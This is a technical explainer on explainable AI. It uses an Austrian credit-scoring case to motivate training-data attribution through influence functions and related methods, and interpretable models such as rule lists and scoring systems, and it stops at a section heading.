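# Making AI models explainable: tracing outputs to training data, interpretable models, and probing one model with another

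## Three ways to make a model explainable, and what accountability requires

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why a computer model produced a particular output. Most such models are made by fitting a program to data, without a person writing out the rules, so even their designers may not know why an input led to a particular result. Designers can address this in three broad ways. They can trace an output back to the training data that influenced it, build a model whose computation a person can read, or use a second program to probe a model that nobody can read.

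A case from Austria shows why someone might want all three. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she had failed an automated credit check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to the law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Her complaint reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled that an explanation must let her "understand and challenge the automated decision", in the words of its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

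She could have asked which past data led to this result. Training-data attribution addresses this question. It rates training examples by how much each contributed to a given output. She could also have asked how the model got from her details to her score. That is easy to answer if the agency uses an interpretable model, which is built so that a person can follow how its parts produce the output. Or she could have asked what would have changed the result. External probing addresses this by running altered versions of her details through the model and checking the outputs.

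### Models, training and black boxes

An AI model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers describing a case and produces a number, a label or a piece of text. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters using examples whose right answers are known.

Take an invented credit model with one input, the number of payments a person has missed in the past:

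estimated chance of default = 0.05 + w × missed payments

The parameter w is the weight on each missed payment. In this example, w is currently 0.10, and the 0.05 stays fixed for simplicity. The next training example is a past customer who missed two payments and then defaulted. The model predicts a 0.05 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.25 chance that she defaults, but the right answer is 1. The loss measures how wrong the prediction is, and using squared error, it is (1 − 0.25)² = 0.5625.

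The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast it rises or falls as a parameter changes. Here it is −2 × 2 × (1 − 0.25) = −3, so increasing w would reduce the loss. Training moves the parameter a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.01, w goes from 0.10 to 0.13, the estimate for this customer rises to 0.31, and the loss drops to about 0.48.

Real training does the same with many parameters and many examples. Write θ for all the parameters together, f for the model, xᵢ and yᵢ for the input and the known answer of example i, and ℓ for the loss on one example. Training then looks for a θ that makes the average loss over n examples small:

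L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

It gets there by repeating the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient (now a list of slopes, one for each parameter) and η is the step size. Each step usually uses only a small batch of the examples.

An applicant with three missed payments comes to a lender that refuses anyone above 0.40. Her estimate is 0.05 + 0.13 × 3 = 0.44, so the lender turns her down. In a model this small, all of her questions have exact answers. The formula is the whole computation. With two missed payments, she would have scored 0.31 and got the phone contract. As for the past data, suppose the defaulting customer's record was used only in the training step described above, and training stopped right after it. Without that record, w would have stayed at 0.10, and she would have scored 0.35 and got the contract.

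The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in a model's behaviour when that example is removed and the model is trained again. The finished model does not store these effects. The only trace of the stranger's record is 0.03 of a weight, and nothing in the model shows where that amount came from.

Models become harder to explain as they grow. A neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, is a stack of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes them through a simple curved or bent function. The resulting intermediate numbers are called activations. A large language model has billions of parameters. Anyone with access can print them all out, but no single weight corresponds to "per missed payment" any longer, and following the arithmetic by hand doesn't help a reader understand the model.

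Such a model is a black box, meaning that its inputs and outputs are visible but its computation is hidden or too complex to follow. If the lender kept the toy formula secret, it would be a black box to the applicant, and publishing it would solve the problem. A neural network would still be too complex to follow after it was published. *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* (Kim and Doshi-Velez, 2021) notes more generally that releasing code lets outsiders run a system and test it in different scenarios, but the code may still be unreadable.

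### Highlighting the input, highlighting the data

Two kinds of explanation look alike because both list things that "mattered" to a prediction. One highlights parts of the input. A saliency map, for example, weights each input feature by how sensitive the prediction is to it (on a photograph, it colours in the pixels with the most weight). The other highlights examples in the training data. The standard tool for this is an influence function, a formula that estimates how leaving out one example would change the prediction, without retraining the model. Kim and Doshi-Velez classify both as inspection of a finished model, which is reasonable as a way to sort techniques.

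The difference is large for the applicant. Highlighting the input is about how the same model's output would change if she were different, while highlighting the training data is about how her result would change if the model had been trained on different data. If the highlighted input is "your three missed payments", she can check whether there really were three. She can do very little by herself with a training example such as "the record of a customer who defaulted in 2019", though it could matter a great deal to a regulator who suspects that the agency trained its model on bad records.

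Explanations can also be either built into a model or post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. With an interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or the toy formula, "the model and the explanation of it are the same", as Kim and Doshi-Velez put it. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so somebody has to show that the two match.

How bad is that? Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, thinks it is fatal. His targets are methods such as LIME and SHAP, which summarise how a model's inputs bear on its output, and his complaint is that anyone who disputes such a summary is disputing an approximation of the model, constructed by a different system with a different logic. (He is arguing for an architecture of his own, in which a readable network of probabilities does the reasoning and a language model handles the text around it.)

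The objection is a good one against approximations, but it does not apply to every post-hoc method. If an auditor changes three missed payments to two, runs the agency's actual model again and sees the refusal become an acceptance, the test involves no approximation. The result is a fact about the model, though it covers only one change to one case and does not explain why the model behaves that way. Retraining without one record also avoids approximation, but it requires training the model twice.

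| The applicant's question | Approach | What somebody does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which past data led to this? | Training-data attribution | Measures or estimates how the output would differ if an example had been absent from training | The training data, and usually the parameters |
| How did the model compute the score? | Interpretable model | Reads the computation | The model, built to be readable from the start |
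| What would have changed it? | External probing | Varies the input and records the output, or reads the activations | Permission to run the model; for activations, its internals as well |

The matches in the table are loose. An interpretable model also lets anyone see what would have changed the score by redoing the sum with different inputs. External probing now goes well beyond altering one input at a time. For example, an investigator agent, which is a language model with tools, questions another model and reports what it finds.

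### Explanation as a design requirement

People wanted AI systems to explain themselves before those systems became opaque. In the 1970s, AI mostly meant expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. This took almost no extra work, because the program used symbols that people could more or less read, so a trace of its steps could serve as the explanation.

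Even so, users were not always satisfied. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), write that these systems did not give users what they needed to understand them, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. The systems were also too brittle for real-world problems. The machine-learning models that replaced them worked much better but produced no readable trace.

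The abbreviation XAI dates from a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. According to the survey *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it became popular only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it. On 10 August 2016, DARPA published a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, for a four-year programme. The programme began in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation.

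The call set out three strategies. "Deep explanation" meant modifying neural networks to learn features a person can name, or to generate explanations. "Interpretable models" meant other techniques that learn more structured or causal models. "Model induction" meant experimenting on any model as a black box to infer an approximate, explainable one. The programme's retrospective, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), used the same three categories.

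The call's list of strategies only partly overlaps with the three approaches in the table. Interpretable models are on both lists, and model induction is a form of external probing. Deep explanation can be built-in or post-hoc. The explanation is built in when a network learns nameable features, but the call also suggested training a second network to write explanations for the first. Tracing an output back to training examples was not one of the strategies, although one project in the retrospective was a debugging tool for displaying poisoned training datasets, meaning ones that somebody has tampered with.

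The intended user of DARPA's programme matters more for accountability. The programme was meant to serve end users, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to follow up, or an operator deciding when to rely on an autonomous vehicle. The programme manager, Gunning (2016), in slides also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions such a user would want to ask: "Why did you do that?", "Why not something else?", "When can I trust you?", and "How do I correct an error?" In the Austrian case, the end user is the phone operator, not the woman who wanted the contract and on whom the system was used.

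The measures of success followed from that choice. In his slides, Gunning proposed scoring explanations by the user's satisfaction, the user's mental model of the system, performance on the task, and appropriate trust. He listed the ability to identify and correct errors last and marked it "extra credit". But a person who has been wrongly refused needs an explanation mainly to get the error corrected. None of these measures directly compares an explanation with the computation behind it, though asking users to predict what the system will do next comes closest.

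The programme's user studies had around 12,700 participants. The psychology team had hoped to produce a computational model of explanation but had to settle for a descriptive one. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), which draws lessons from one team's part of the programme, reports that people form "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI works, and that these ideas are often hard to dislodge. The retrospective found no universal solution, because different people need different explanations. Its example was a doctor, who explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, the patient and a medical review board. The review board is a different kind of audience because it can take action against the doctor, whereas a colleague or patient may want only to understand.

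### What accountability adds

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and that kind of audience, which he called a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor is a person or an organisation. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, and the consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. Bovens wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition isn't specific to them.

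He also insisted that transparency is not enough, because information can be public without any particular body scrutinising it. For example, an agency that publishes its scoring formula is still not accountable if it has no obligation to answer to anyone.

Computer scientists often mean something narrower by accountability. Kim and Doshi-Velez define it as "being able to ascertain whether an AI system is behaving as promised". This is useful, and they regard it as necessary for deciding who is to blame. But everyone could agree that a system misbehaved without anyone having to do anything about it. Bovens's definition is more useful here because it shows how much accountability requires beyond an explanation. A model cannot be the actor, because it cannot pay a fine and owes nobody a justification. An actor can use an explanation of the model to give its account, and a forum can use it to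 question the actor. Four tests determine whether an explanation is good enough for these purposes.

An explanation should be faithful, meaning that it matches what actually produced the output. A clear and plausible explanation can still be wrong. In its call, DARPA suggested techniques that would "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, which might satisfy a user but would mislead a court. A faithful explanation serves its purpose even when it reveals that a decision was made for a reason nobody could defend.

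One test of an explanation is whether the affected person can use it to contest the decision. Leonelli gives a workable standard, drawn from earlier legal and philosophical work. The person must be able to examine the reasoning, find a specific point of disagreement and challenge the decision on that basis. "You missed three payments, each adds 0.13, and we refuse above 0.40" meets this standard, since the person may have proof of missing only two, but "Your payment history was a factor" does not. A full printout of a neural network's parameters would be a faithful explanation but would not meet the standard either.

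Accountability depends partly on whether someone other than the model's owner can check the explanation. If only the credit agency can run the model, the forum has to take the agency's word that its explanation is true. Outside bodies with limited access can still probe a model if the method needs only inputs and outputs, which Kim and Doshi-Velez count among the method's benefits. Reading an interpretable model requires access to the model itself, which its owner may call a trade secret. Checking a training-data attribution generally requires the training data as well, which in this case consists of other people's credit histories.

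The remaining test is whether the explanation identifies a party who can answer for the decision. The toy example has several candidates. The agency trained the model that arrived at 0.13. An earlier creditor supplied the record of the customer who defaulted, and if that record was false, the error began there. The lender set the threshold for refusal at 0.40. That threshold is not in the model or its training data, so even a complete and faithful account of the model would omit it. If the lender had set it at 0.45, the applicant would have got the contract with the same score of 0.44.

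## The mathematics of tracing an output to training data

In the toy credit model, finding out what one past customer's record had done was easy: leave the record out, train again and compare. To write this down for any model, let θ̂ be the parameters that training produces from all n examples, and θ̂₋z the parameters it produces without example z. Let q be the query, meaning the case or output that someone wants explained, and L(q, θ) the model's loss on it. The leave-one-out effect of z is then

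L(q, θ̂₋z) − L(q, θ̂)

For a language model, the loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that text. A positive effect therefore means that z made the text more likely, and a negative effect means that z made it less likely.

Measuring the exact leave-one-out effect of every training example takes one complete training run per example. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) scored samples of 5 million sentences for language models that are small by current standards. Exact measurement would have required 5 million more training runs. Influence functions estimate the same effects from the model already trained.

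### Reweighting one example

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how much a single unusual observation can change an estimate. They date from a 1974 paper by the statistician Frank Hampel, and Cook and others soon used similar ideas to check regression models. Their datasets were tiny. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which brought the method into modern machine learning, mentions a case with 24 examples and 10 parameters.

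The derivation starts by turning a yes-or-no change (the example is in or out) into a dial. Give z a little extra weight ε in training:

θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0, this is ordinary training, where every example has a weight of 1/n. Setting ε to −1/n therefore cancels z's weight and removes z from the training objective. To estimate the effect of that removal, we find how fast the parameters change with ε at ε = 0 and assume that this rate stays constant down to ε = −1/n.

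At a minimum, the slope is zero. So for every ε,

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Now let ε be small and call the resulting shift in the parameters Δ. The slope of the average training loss was zero before the shift. After it, the slope is about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, explained below. The second term is about ε ∇L(z, θ̂). The two must cancel, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). Setting ε = −1/n gives the estimated shift from removing z:

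θ̂₋z − θ̂ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the loss, or how the gradient changes as the parameters move. With one parameter it is a single number, large if the loss forms a narrow valley and small if the valley is wide and flat. With p parameters it is a p × p table, and multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, is the equivalent of dividing by the curvature. Removing z pushes the parameters in some direction, but they don't move far if the loss on the other examples rises steeply in that direction. Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points.

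The last step goes from the parameters to the query. Multiply the shift by the slope of the query's loss:

L(q, θ̂₋z) − L(q, θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The ᵀ marks a dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers on either side entry by entry and adds up the results.

The sign of a score depends on the convention used. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to z, so their formula has a minus sign and a helpful example gets a negative score. Sindlinger and colleagues report the effect of removal, as above, so a helpful example gets a positive score. Anyone who receives a list of scores in a dispute needs to know which convention was used, because the same number could mean that a record supported the output or opposed it.

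Any smooth function of the parameters can replace the query's loss. The applicant's credit score qualifies, but the lender's decision does not, because it switches abruptly at the 0.40 threshold and is constant everywhere else. An influence score therefore measures how far a training record moved the credit score, and finding out whether that changed the decision takes a separate check.

### An example with three debts

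Suppose a model predicts the same debt θ for everyone and is trained on three debts x of 1, 2 and 9 thousand euros. With the loss ½(θ − x)², the best θ is the mean, 4. Retraining without the 9 gives θ = 1.5.

The slope of the loss on the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, the curvature is 1 and n is 3. The estimated shift is therefore (1/3) × (−5) = −5/3, which gives an influence estimate of 4 − 5/3 = 2.33. The shift is in the right direction but a third too small.

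With extra weight ε on the 9, the exact fitted value is (4 + 9ε)/(1 + ε), a curve that falls to 1.5 at ε = −1/3. The influence function uses the tangent to that curve at ε = 0, the line 4 + 5ε, which falls only to 2.33 at the same point. For a mean, the exact change is always the residual (the gap between the example and the fitted value) divided by n − 1, while the estimated change is the residual divided by n. With a million examples, the two differ by one part in a million.

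Suppose the query is a new customer whose debt turns out to be 10. The loss on her is 18 and its slope is −6, so the estimated effect of removing the 9 is (−6) × (−5/3) = +10. Removing the record raises her loss, which means the record helped her prediction. The exact effect is +18.1. The estimate differs because the formula approximates two curves with straight lines, one for the fitted value and one for her loss. For a customer whose debt is 1, the estimated effect is −5, so the same record harmed the prediction, and its influence therefore depends on which output is being traced.

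Koh and Liang also give a formula for correcting a record instead of deleting it, which subtracts the old record's gradient from the new one's. If the 9 was a misprint for 3, the estimated shift is −(1/3) × (1 − (−5)) = −2, which gives an estimate of 2. This matches the new mean exactly here because the number of examples and the curvature stay the same. For a person disputing a false record, correction is often a better counterfactual than deletion, since an accurate creditor would have supplied a true record rather than none.

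### Influence and resemblance

A simpler approach is to search for training examples that resemble the query. For text, the standard tool is BM25, a search formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) contrasts such "corroborative" matching with "contributive" attribution, which estimates how the output would have differed if the training data had been different. A match can show that the training data contained support for an output, but not that the output would have changed without the matching document.

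Koh and Liang work out the influence formula for logistic regression, a simple classifier, and find that a training example's influence depends on how badly the model fits it as well as how closely it resembles the query. Examples that the model fits badly can dominate, but an example that it already predicts well has a gradient near zero and so has hardly any influence, however close the resemblance.

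The Hessian also affects which training examples appear helpful. In a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving it out made every training 7 look helpful for recognising a 7, but including it showed that many were harmful. In a neural network that sorted photographs of dogs and fish, some of the most helpful training images for recognising a fish were pictures of dogs.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, say that attribution "seeks causal influence rather than lexical similarity". But several studies found BM25, a word-search method, better than gradient methods at locating documents that state a given fact. These results don't necessarily show that gradient methods measure influence badly. If a thousand documents state the fact, a word search should find them, while the leave-one-out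 effect of each may rightly be close to zero. Someone who wants to know where a claim could have come from may still be better served by BM25, which also takes less computation.

### Making the formula affordable

For a model with 100 million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁶ entries, and inverting it is harder still. Koh and Liang avoid constructing either matrix. They compute s = H⁻¹∇L(q, θ̂) once per query, then score each training example with a single dot product, s · ∇L(z, θ̂). Software can multiply H by a list of numbers in roughly the time it takes to compute a gradient, so it can find s by repeatedly trying a value, checking how far Hs is from the query's gradient, and adjusting. This is still too slow for large language models, so researchers have looked for faster substitutes.

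The method that takes the least computation drops the curvature and compares the gradients directly. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this by estimating how training steps change the query's loss. A step on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), so it lowers the query's loss by about η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training.

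In the credit model, the step on the defaulting customer had a slope of −3 and a step size of 0.01. One applicant has three missed payments but would have repaid. At w = 0.10, the weight before that step, the slope of her loss is 2 × 3 × 0.35 = 2.1, so the defaulter's TracIn score is 0.01 × 2.1 × (−3) = −0.063. This means the defaulter's record raised the applicant's loss by an estimated 0.063. The exact increase is 0.071.

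Many implementations use only the final model, a variant known as gradient similarity, which needs no curvature. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the curvature correction favours influence specific to a concept over changes that disturb the model broadly. Without this correction, two texts can get a high score because of something nearly all texts share.

TrackStar, by Chang and colleagues (2025), restores some of the correction with little computation. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it from p numbers to a far smaller k. This roughly preserves dot products, so an auditor can store one short list per training example and reuse it for every query. TrackStar then shrinks the directions that are large in most of the compressed gradients. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the result only loosely tracks the real Hessian. In their version, each gradient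 is also scaled to length one, so that a few huge ones don't dominate. The score is then a cosine between −1 and 1, which can rank examples but no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

K-FAC approximates the curvature more closely, treating each layer separately. For one input to a layer, the gradient of the layer's weights is the product of two lists, the incoming activations and the slopes of the loss at the layer's output. If the two vary independently, the layer's curvature is the Kronecker product of two tables, one for the activations and one for the slopes. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces one table of a trillion entries with two tables of a million entries each.

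EK-FAC refines K-FAC by making another pass over the data to measure the strength of the curvature more accurately. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it to extend influence functions to large language models. The extra pass may not be worth it, because K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings correlated at 0.97 or above in a small check by Sindlinger and colleagues.

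*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applied several of these shortcuts to models of up to 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors. Each benchmark run scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens (word pieces). The results show that the methods can run on models this large, but give little indication of the computing resources needed to score all of such a model's training data.

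Berdoz and colleagues avoid computing gradients for the training examples by reversing the comparison. The influence formula gives the same number if the query q and the training example z change places, so a researcher can train the model a little on the query and measure how the loss on each training example changes. Their method trains one model ten steps towards the generated text and another ten steps away from it, then ranks the training examples by the absolute difference in their loss between the two models. Because the difference is absolute, the ranking doesn't distinguish examples that supported the output from those that opposed it.

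### What neural networks break

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that each dataset leads to one set of parameters. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions.

Developers often stop training before the minimum, to save computing time or because the model has started to memorise its data. The slope is then not zero at θ̂, and retraining without an example also changes the model by training it further.

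The Hessian can't be inverted when the loss has zero curvature in some direction. If two of a model's weights only ever appear as a sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the model's output. The curvature in that direction is zero, so inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by zero. Networks with more parameters than examples have many such directions, and the curvature can also be negative. The usual fix is to replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative curvature for the usual losses, and then add a positive number λ to the curvature in every direction. Adding λ, called damping, guarantees an inverse but also changes the answer. In the model of three debts, a damping of 1 doubles the curvature from 1 to 2, which halves the estimated shift and moves the estimate from 2.33 to 3.17, further from the true value of 1.5.

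Training is also partly random, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the error of any attribution method into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from this randomness. If the randomness isn't fixed, even the best possible method can predict only the average result of retraining. That describes the training procedure, but a person refused by a particular model has reason to ask about that model. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that only changes to the data can change the trained model.

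### An accurate answer to a different question

If the damped formula doesn't estimate the effect of retraining a neural network, what does it estimate? Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, trace the disagreement between influence estimates and retraining to five sources:

1. Retraining normally starts from scratch, while the formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters (the warm-start gap).
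2. Damping holds the parameters close to where they were (the proximity gap).
3. If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer (the non-convergence gap).
4. The formula follows a straight line where the true response curves (linearisation error).
5. Software finds H⁻¹∇L only approximately (solver error).

They describe only the last two as errors. The first three are differences between questions, and they accounted for most of the disagreement in their experiments. For most of the neural networks, the two errors were at least ten times smaller than those differences.

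The question that the formula does fit has an unwieldy name, the proximal Bregman response function. Write θˢ for the parameters at which training stopped. The function gives the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ; θ), f(xᵢ; θˢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

D is a Bregman divergence, a penalty for changing the trained model's predictions. With the loss used for the debts, it is half the squared difference between the new prediction and the old one. The middle term rewards a worse fit to z, and the last keeps the parameters near θˢ. Together, the terms describe where the model would end up if it had to unlearn z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters roughly as they are.

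For the three debts with λ = 1, the exact answer to this question is 3. The damped estimate of 3.17 therefore approximates the response function well, but it is far from the retrained value of 1.5.

Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. They trained five kinds of image network on handwritten digits and removed one random example at a time, 20 times. They then measured the correlation between the change in test loss and the influence estimate, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

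| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | Response function | Response function, ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, the individual figures for retraining are noisy, and I wouldn't read the negative ones as a real reversal.

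The gap between those columns and the response function is too wide to be noise. The last column gives reason for caution, though, because people mostly use these scores to rank examples, and the rankings for LeNet agreed only moderately.

Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and the actual effects of retraining for a small neural network. They retrained the network from its existing parameters, which removes the warm-start gap.

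Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the response function rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining, and that this is often good enough. Finding mislabelled examples, for instance, doesn't depend on exact retraining. For a network that stopped training early, they suggest that the response function may be the better target, since leave-one-out retraining mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of extra training.

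Whether that reply succeeds depends on the use. An auditor choosing a hundred records to check by hand can rely on the response function, because whether a record is false doesn't depend on the method used to find it. But the claim that an applicant would have got her contract if a record had never existed is about retraining. If the cut-off in the debt example were 2, the damped estimate of 3.17 and the retrained value of 1.5 would lead to opposite decisions.

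### Following the training run

Other researchers keep the original question and follow the training run itself, which requires neither a minimum nor an inverse. Suppose training uses z at step t of a run with T steps. In the version for plain gradient descent, which Hara and colleagues proposed in 2019, the estimated effect of leaving z out of that step is

η_t ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1})] ∇L(z, θ_t)

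The right-hand gradient gives the change that z made to the parameters. Each bracketed factor represents one later training step, which shrinks that change in directions where the loss is curved but not where it is flat. With a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, for example, 90% of the change remains after one step and about 35% after ten. SOURCE, a method from 2024, approximates how later updates affect an example's influence.

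Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that most trajectory-based methods assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that averages past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Deriving the formula for AdamW made the estimates more accurate. The remaining error grew with the step size and with the number of training steps after a record was used, so records used early in a long run are the hardest to trace.

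MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, treats the whole run as one function f that takes a weight for each training example and returns the output of interest. It computes the exact slope of f with respect to every weight. The predicted output for any other choice of weights w is

f(1) + ∇f(1)ᵀ(w − 1)

where 1 stands for a weight of one on every example, and removing an example sets its weight to zero. The slopes come from REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that works through the run in reverse. "Exact" describes the slope only. The step from the slope to a removal is still a straight line, like the one that gave 2.33 for the debts.

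The line is useful only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, so developers have to modify them first. One pass of REPLAY also takes about as much computation as training, according to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026). *MathaMAGICal* reports that the calculation overflowed on a full run of an 86-million-parameter model but worked over short stretches. An outside auditor would also need the starting parameters and the order of the examples, which only the developer has.

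### Groups of examples

Disputes often concern a whole source, such as every record from one creditor, rather than a single record. The usual way to score a group is to add up the scores of its members. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out that this additivity comes from the straight-line approximation. The true effects of retraining don't have to add up.

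If the debt example had a second 9, the data would be 1, 2, 9 and 9, and the mean would be 5.25. Removing one 9 lowers the mean by 1.25. Removing both lowers it by 3.75, three times as much, because the remaining 9 keeps the mean high after the first removal. Adding the two influence estimates gives a drop of only 1.88. Duplicated text can produce a more extreme case. If two documents contain the same sentence, deleting either one may change almost nothing, while deleting both could stop the model from producing that sentence.

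The reverse also happens. Two examples with different labels can do more together than the sum of their separate effects. Heo and colleagues show that, in a classifier, similar examples with the same label tend to be redundant and similar examples with different labels tend to complement each other. They add a term to the formula for each pair in the group:

(1/2n²) Σᵢⱼ uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ̂)

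Here H_f is the curvature of the quantity being explained. In their tests, including the term tracked retraining better than plain addition did, but it corrects only the second half of the derivation, from parameters to output. The combined parameter shift is still estimated by adding the individual shifts. In the example with two 9s, if the output of interest is the mean itself, the whole discrepancy is in the parameter shift and the extra term is zero. Basu and colleagues had earlier corrected the shift instead, though their estimator did worse on non-linear models.

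Larger groups make the problem worse. Bae and colleagues saw linearisation error rise sharply as they removed more of the training data. A creditor who supplied thousands of near-identical false records could therefore look almost blameless if an auditor scored the records one at a time and added up the scores. For a small model with few suppliers, the auditor can do better by retraining without each supplier's whole file. That takes one run per supplier, or several per supplier to average out the randomness of training.

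## The mathematics of models that can be read directly

Training-data attribution has to reconstruct how each example affected the model. The model's own computation can be inspected directly, but only some models have steps that a person can follow.

People can read a model if it has few parts, its inputs have meaningful names, and its output is an exact function of parts they can inspect. A weighted sum of 10,000 inputs is exact but has too many parts to take in. A short formula over the brightness of single pixels is hard to interpret because each pixel means little by itself. A LIME summary of a neural network is short and uses named inputs, but it only approximates the network.

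*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that interpretability has no all-purpose definition because it depends on the field. For tabular data, Rudin often favours models with few parts, since people can handle only about seven things at once. A longer model can still give short explanations. One of her example models refuses a loan if any condition on a list holds, such as four or more bad past trades. Even if the list had hundreds of conditions, a single one that applied to a customer would be enough to explain her refusal, though she would get the loan only if none applied.

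### Rule lists and scoring systems

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader works through in order until one applies. Rudin gives this one, which predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
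- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS derived it from Florida court data. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

Older methods add one condition at a time, taking whichever looks best at that step. According to Rudin, they might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. CORELS finds the best list overall without checking every possible list. For example, because later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones, it can discard every list whose opening rules already score worse than the best complete list found so far. The search took under a minute on the Florida data. If the best short list predicts badly,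 the developer knows that the search wasn't at fault, since no better list of that kind exists.

A scoring system gives points for each condition that holds and adds them up. Rudin's example predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. Four conditions add a point each, including two or more prior arrests and an age at release of 18 to 24. Being 40 or older subtracts a point. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests who meets no other condition scores 2, which the example's table converts to a risk of 73.1%.

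The conversion from score to probability uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Log-odds of zero mean a probability of 0.5. In this scoring system, the log-odds are the score minus 1, so a score of 2 gives log-odds of 1 and a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.731.

An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the points. Write xᵢⱼ = 1 if condition j holds for person i and 0 if it doesn't, and yᵢ = +1 if that person was arrested and −1 if not. RiskSLIM looks for whole numbers bⱼ between −10 and 10 that minimise

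(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of bⱼ that are not zero)

The first part is the logistic loss, which is small when the people who were arrested have high scores and the others have low ones. The second part again penalizes length.

Fitting ordinary decimal weights and rounding them would be easier, but Rudin says this tends to give inaccurate models. For instance, two weights of 0.4 both round to zero, although together they add 0.8 to the log-odds. RiskSLIM searches for whole-number weights directly, which takes a few minutes for a moderate number of inputs, whereas one of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build a scoring system by hand.

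### Additive models and a worked credit score

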